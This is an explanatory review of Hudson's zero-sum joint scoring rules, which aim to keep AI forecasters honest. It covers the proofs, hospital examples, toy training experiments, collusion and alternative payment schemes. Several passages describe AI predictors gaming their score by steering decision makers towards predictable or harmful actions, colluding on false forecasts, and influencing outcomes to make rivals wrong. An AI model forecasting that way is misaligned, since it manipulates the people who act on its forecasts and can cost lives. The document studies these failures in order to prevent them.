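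Cryptocurrency organisations such as MetaDAO have begun to use futarchy for real decisions. They typically compare the price of the organisation's token if a proposal passes with its price if the proposal fails. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways in which a proposer can raise the first price above the second without adding corresponding value.

In the simplest case, someone makes a useless proposal that they can withdraw if bad news arrives. Suppose the token will be worth $120 after good news and $80 after bad news. If withdrawal counts as failure, the token trades at $120 conditional on the proposal passing and $80 conditional on it failing, so the market approves a proposal that does nothing. The post concludes that such systems still need human reviewers to screen proposals, which means people again make some of the judgements that futarchy was meant to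 leave to prices.

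## Scoring several predictors against each other

Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result applies only to a lone forecaster, who can profit by lying about the action the reader doesn't take. Hudson escapes the result by asking two or more predictors for conditional forecasts and scoring each on how much better it did than its rivals. If the reader takes action a, predictor i's expected joint score is

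S_i = s(p_i, q) − the average of s(p_j, q) over the other predictors j.

Here p_i is predictor i's forecast for action a, q is the true distribution of outcomes under that action, and s is a symmetric strictly proper scoring rule, such as the quadratic score. The joint scores always add up to zero.

Scoring predictors against each other removes the reward for steering the reader towards a predictable action. In Othman and Sandholm's example, a lone forecaster gained by getting the reader to take the worse action. If two predictors honestly forecast the worse action, both score −0.562, so each has a joint score of zero, the same as if the reader had taken the better action. Neither predictor would gain by making the outcome less predictable, since that would lower both scores equally.

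### Two models and one patient

In Hudson's version of the hospital example, a patient has a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Under the quadratic rule, a single model's expected squared error is 0.16 if the patient gets the care and 0.09 if he doesn't. The model therefore does best by forecasting that the risk with care is above 90%, so that the hospital withholds it.

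Suppose the hospital instead consults two models, A and B, and believes whichever gives the lower risk for each option. Both correctly forecast 90% without care. Their joint scores then depend on what they say about the risk with care:

| A's forecast with care | B's forecast with care | Extra care | A's squared error | B's squared error | A's joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
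| 95% | 20% | Yes | 0.72 | 0.16 | −0.56 |
| 20% | 95% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 95% | 95% | No | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

Whichever of these forecasts B gives, A scores 0.56 higher with an honest forecast. If both forecasts are dishonest, the patient goes without care and neither model gains, but either could win by giving an honest forecast instead.

### The theorem and its proof

Hudson's main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities for every action. For each action, the reader believes the forecast she likes best, and then she takes the action that looks best. With two or more predictors, honest reporting by all of them is a Nash equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the reader takes the action that is truly best and all the predictors forecast it honestly. The proof shows that any other outcome would leave some predictor with a way to gain:

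1. A predictor that is honest about every action expects a joint score of at least zero, because no rival can beat the truth on average. The scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium every predictor expects exactly zero.
2. Suppose someone makes an action look better than the best action really is. The reader takes an action with an inflated forecast. Some predictor can then be honest about that action without changing the reader's choice, because a rival's inflated forecast still stands. It would expect more than zero, so this isn't an equilibrium.
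3. Suppose nobody does that, but someone understates the best action. A rival that forecasts it honestly will be believed, so the reader takes it and the rival expects more than zero. This isn't an equilibrium either.
4. The reader therefore takes the best action, and since s is strictly proper, each predictor does best by forecasting that action honestly.

A reader may not want to ignore the less favourable forecast whenever predictors disagree. Hudson proves that the reader can average the forecasts instead if there are exactly two predictors and the reader's preferences satisfy a standard condition, which holds for anyone who maximises an expected value.

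If a hospital chooses the treatment with the highest average forecast, three models can settle on false forecasts. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of surviving with treatment X and an 80% chance with treatment Y, but all three models forecast 0% for X and 80% for Y. Even if one switches to 100% for X and 0% for Y, the averages are 33% and 53%, so the hospital still chooses Y. No model can gain by changing its forecasts alone, so the false forecasts are an equilibrium. With only two models, one could forecast 90% for X and 0% for Y. The averages would be 45% and 40%, the hospital would choose X, and that model would outscore its rival by 0.81.

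According to Hudson, averaging still works with more predictors if groups of them can change their forecasts together, since two of the three models could then get X chosen. It also works if the reader occasionally leaves a randomly chosen predictor out of the average.

### Forecasts for the other actions

Predictors have no direct reason to be accurate about an action the reader won't take, but a rival can win by exposing a large enough lie. In the example with treatments X and Y, suppose the hospital believes the more favourable forecast, and one model puts survival with Y at 60% when the true rate is 80%. A rival could forecast slightly over 90% for Y, which would make the hospital choose Y. The rival would then win, because its forecast would be about 10 points from the truth and the first model's would be 20. Under the quadratic rule, no equilibrium forecast for Y can be below about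 70%.

The reader can get fully honest forecasts for several actions by choosing among those actions at random. Unlike a reader with a single forecaster, she needs to randomise only over actions she would accept if she knew the truth. A hospital could therefore compare two reasonable treatments without risking a terrible one.

Hudson also considers a reader who always takes an action on which the predictors disagree, if there is one. The only equilibrium is then for the predictors to be honest about every action, but small errors in their forecasts would lead her to choose an action regardless of her preferences.

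### Why the rule has to be zero-sum

Hudson proves that joint scoring rules of this form are the only symmetric ones that work for every consistent set of preferences a reader might have. The designer may also add to a predictor's score an amount that depends only on its rivals' forecasts, since the predictor's own report can't change that amount. The theorem doesn't rule out paying forecasters in shares of the reader's project, because such payments favour particular outcomes and so aren't symmetric.

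Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident and that developers have to build them in. This applies to predictors that maximise their scores, whereas retraining on past outcomes can produce honest forecasts without joint scoring, as it did for the newspaper.

### One public forecast

Joint scoring can also help when the forecast isn't conditional on an action. Suppose a newspaper publishes its forecast of a bank run, and a second predictor reads it and submits a forecast that stays sealed until the outcome is known. If the newspaper announces 100%, the chance of a run is 94.6%, so the second predictor submits 94.6% and wins by about 0.003 on average. If the newspaper announces p and the chance of a run is then f(p), its expected joint score is −(p − f(p))², which is zero for an honest forecast, where p = f(p), and negative for any other.

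Boeken and colleagues estimate the same quantity by scoring many outcomes of one forecast. The sealed forecast lets us score the newspaper on a single bank, provided the second predictor knows how depositors will respond. But the newspaper expects a score of zero whether it announces 10%, 60% or 90%, so it has no reason to choose the forecast that spares the bank.

### The toy experiments

Hudson tested joint scoring in the simulation where a model learned to steer a decision maker among eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes. The test compared the original training with two zero-sum versions. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, it competed against a variant of itself with parts of the neural network randomly switched off (dropout), so their forecasts differed slightly.

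Both zero-sum versions prevented the steering. Accuracy rose for the chosen action and across all eight actions. The decision maker's results kept improving after those of the model trained alone had levelled off. The differences from the model trained alone were statistically significant.

A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to steer. Competing against an identical copy removed the behaviour about as fast as a stop-gradient did. The dropout version removed it faster, reached higher accuracy and gave the decision maker better results. Its advantage was statistically significant over the stop-gradient but not over the identical copy. Hudson presents these comparisons as graphs and doesn't quantify the difference in speed.

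Scoring a model against an identical copy has a similar effect to a stop-gradient. Moving the decision maker towards an easier action raises both scores by the same amount, so the reward for steering cancels out of the update. Developers who train only with gradients could therefore get the same protection from a stop-gradient. Joint scoring matters more for a predictor that searches for its best-scoring forecast, because that search has no gradient to stop.

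The results changed little when the decision maker averaged the forecasts, when Hudson used the quadratic rule instead of the logarithmic one, or when more than two predictors competed. The tests show that the mechanism can work, but they all used the same kind of small artificial environment, so they don't show how it would perform with a capable model and real readers.

### Copies as rivals

Using copies of one model avoids training a second and makes the theorem's assumption of equal knowledge more plausible. Turtel's and Han's teams already did something close to this when they trained forecasting models by comparing several answers from one model.

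Identical copies raise another problem, because each scores zero whenever they make the same forecast. A model that reasons causally treats its copy's forecast as fixed, so it expects lying to lower its score. A model that reasons evidentially may conclude that its copy will tell the same lie. It then expects to score zero whatever it forecasts, so the scoring gives it no reason to be honest.

Language models may treat a copy's forecast as fixed, or they may expect it to match their own. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested models in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Models cooperated more when told that the other player was similar to them, and reasoning that similar players will choose alike appeared in up to 96% of cases. Some models, including GPT models, tended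 to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker. These results make it unsafe to assume that every model treats its copy's forecast as fixed. They don't show that copies would lie together in a zero-sum game, because cooperation there can't raise both players' scores.

### When one predictor knows more

Joint scoring can fail if the predictors have different information. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of surviving with an old treatment and a 10% chance with a new one. Model A knows this, but model B mistakenly forecasts 50% for the old treatment and 55% for the new one. If A is honest, the hospital chooses the old treatment and A beats B by only 0.01. If A instead forecasts 40% for the old treatment, B's 55% is now the highest forecast, so the hospital chooses the new one. A's honest forecast of 10% then beats B's by about 0.20, and the patient will probably die.

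So A gains by steering the hospital towards the question its rival gets most wrong. Hudson writes in his project's progress report that he worked on this problem extensively and now thinks it is unlikely to have a solution without unrealistic assumptions. In his experiments, the small differences that dropout created between copies did not cause dishonesty, but two separately trained models could differ much more.

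### Collusion

With two predictors, the scores add up to zero whatever they report, so they can't both gain by colluding. They could still agree on a lie if they had a goal other than a high score. In the hospital example, two models whose goal was for the patient to go without care could both forecast 95% without lowering either score.

Predictors who disagree can collude to improve their combined score. Suppose two experts think the chance of rain is 40% and 80%, and each is scored separately by the quadratic rule. If both report 60%, their combined squared error falls by 0.08 whether or not it rains. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a proof that every proper scoring rule allows such a guaranteed gain for any group whose members don't all agree.

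Scoring experts against each other doesn't solve this. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) shows that under a competitive rule of the kind Hudson uses, any group of two or more experts that leaves out at least one can profit at the others' expense by colluding. If a third expert joined the two above and did not collude, the pair would take an extra 0.04 from that expert whatever the weather.

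*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) presents payment rules that prevent these guaranteed gains. A group's total payment depends only on the average of its members' reports, and changing that average costs the group money under at least one outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) proposes two mechanisms intended to keep experts truthful even if they collude or see each other's forecasts. It is unclear whether either paper's approach would also remove the incentive to steer a reader's choice.

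### Influence outside the reader's choice

The proof assumes that forecasts affect the outcome only by changing which action the reader takes. A predictor with any other influence could raise its score by making its rivals wrong. Suppose every other predictor expects a certain candidate to win an election. A predictor that could make her withdraw would raise its score by forecasting her defeat and then getting her to withdraw. Joint scoring would reward this even if it made the world harder to predict overall.

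Forecasts can also influence outcomes when the actions are vague. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but not dishes, so a forecast that he won't enjoy his meal might lead him to order something cheap. More specific actions reduce this influence but create many more options to compare. Hudson shows that the reader can repeatedly split the options in half and ask which half leads to the better outcome, so 1,024 options take ten comparisons. Alternatively, a predictor outside the competition can forecast which option she will choose, and she then makes a single comparison between that option and all the others.

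### A recommender and a forecaster

Caspar Oesterheld, who studied paying forecasters in shares, objected that a simpler scheme is possible when two predictors have the same information. One predictor recommends an action, and the reader pays it in proportion to how good the outcome is. The other forecasts the outcome of the recommended action and earns an ordinary proper score. In the hospital example, a recommender paid $100 if the patient survives expects $80 from recommending the extra care and $10 from advising against it. The forecaster then does best by announcing a 20% risk of death, and its forecast can't affect the recommendation if the recommender doesn't see it.

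This scheme works even if the two predictors have different information, so it avoids the main weakness of joint scoring. Hudson replied that someone has to specify the reader's values well enough to reward the recommender, and that anyone who could do this could train an AI system to pursue those values directly. Oesterheld answered that the reader only has to rate the outcome that happens. Under joint scoring, she has to compare whole distributions of outcomes, which may be enormous, and predictors may learn to choose actions whose forecasts merely look good to her.

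Hudson thought it safer for people to see the forecasts and choose for themselves than for a reward based on their ratings to determine the choice. Oesterheld conceded that joint scoring works for a wider range of preferences, including those of a reader who cares about the spread of outcomes as well as their average value, but he doubted that this mattered much.

Which scheme is better depends on which judgement the reader can make more easily. A hospital can record whether a patient survived, so Oesterheld's scheme suits it well, especially if its models have different data. Joint scoring makes more sense when an outcome could corrupt the reader's judgement of it, but only if she can understand the forecasts beforehand.

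### Extensions since 2025

Boeken and colleagues call Hudson's rule a notable solution and offer an alternative that needs only one forecaster. The reader pays her the value of the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus Δ times a strictly proper score on the same scale. This works if the expected values of any two actions differ by more than Δ, because she then loses more by recommending a worse action than she could gain from its being easier to predict.

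In the hospital example, the outcome is worth 0.8 on average with the extra care and 0.1 without it, so Δ could be 0.5. Unlike payment in shares alone, the added score gives the forecaster a strict incentive to report the best action's full distribution of outcomes. The reader has to know in advance that no two actions are almost equally good and put a value on the outcome, which joint scoring avoids.

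Nobody appears to have tested joint scoring on a large language model whose readers act on its forecasts. Hudson now leads Principled Agents, a research nonprofit with related goals, such as getting AI systems to seek people's approval without manipulating them. Its 2026 funding proposal lists joint scoring among past results and mentions no new test of it. In a comment on the proposal, Johannes Treutlein, a former co-author, recommends that Hudson try his ideas early on frontier models and realistic tasks.
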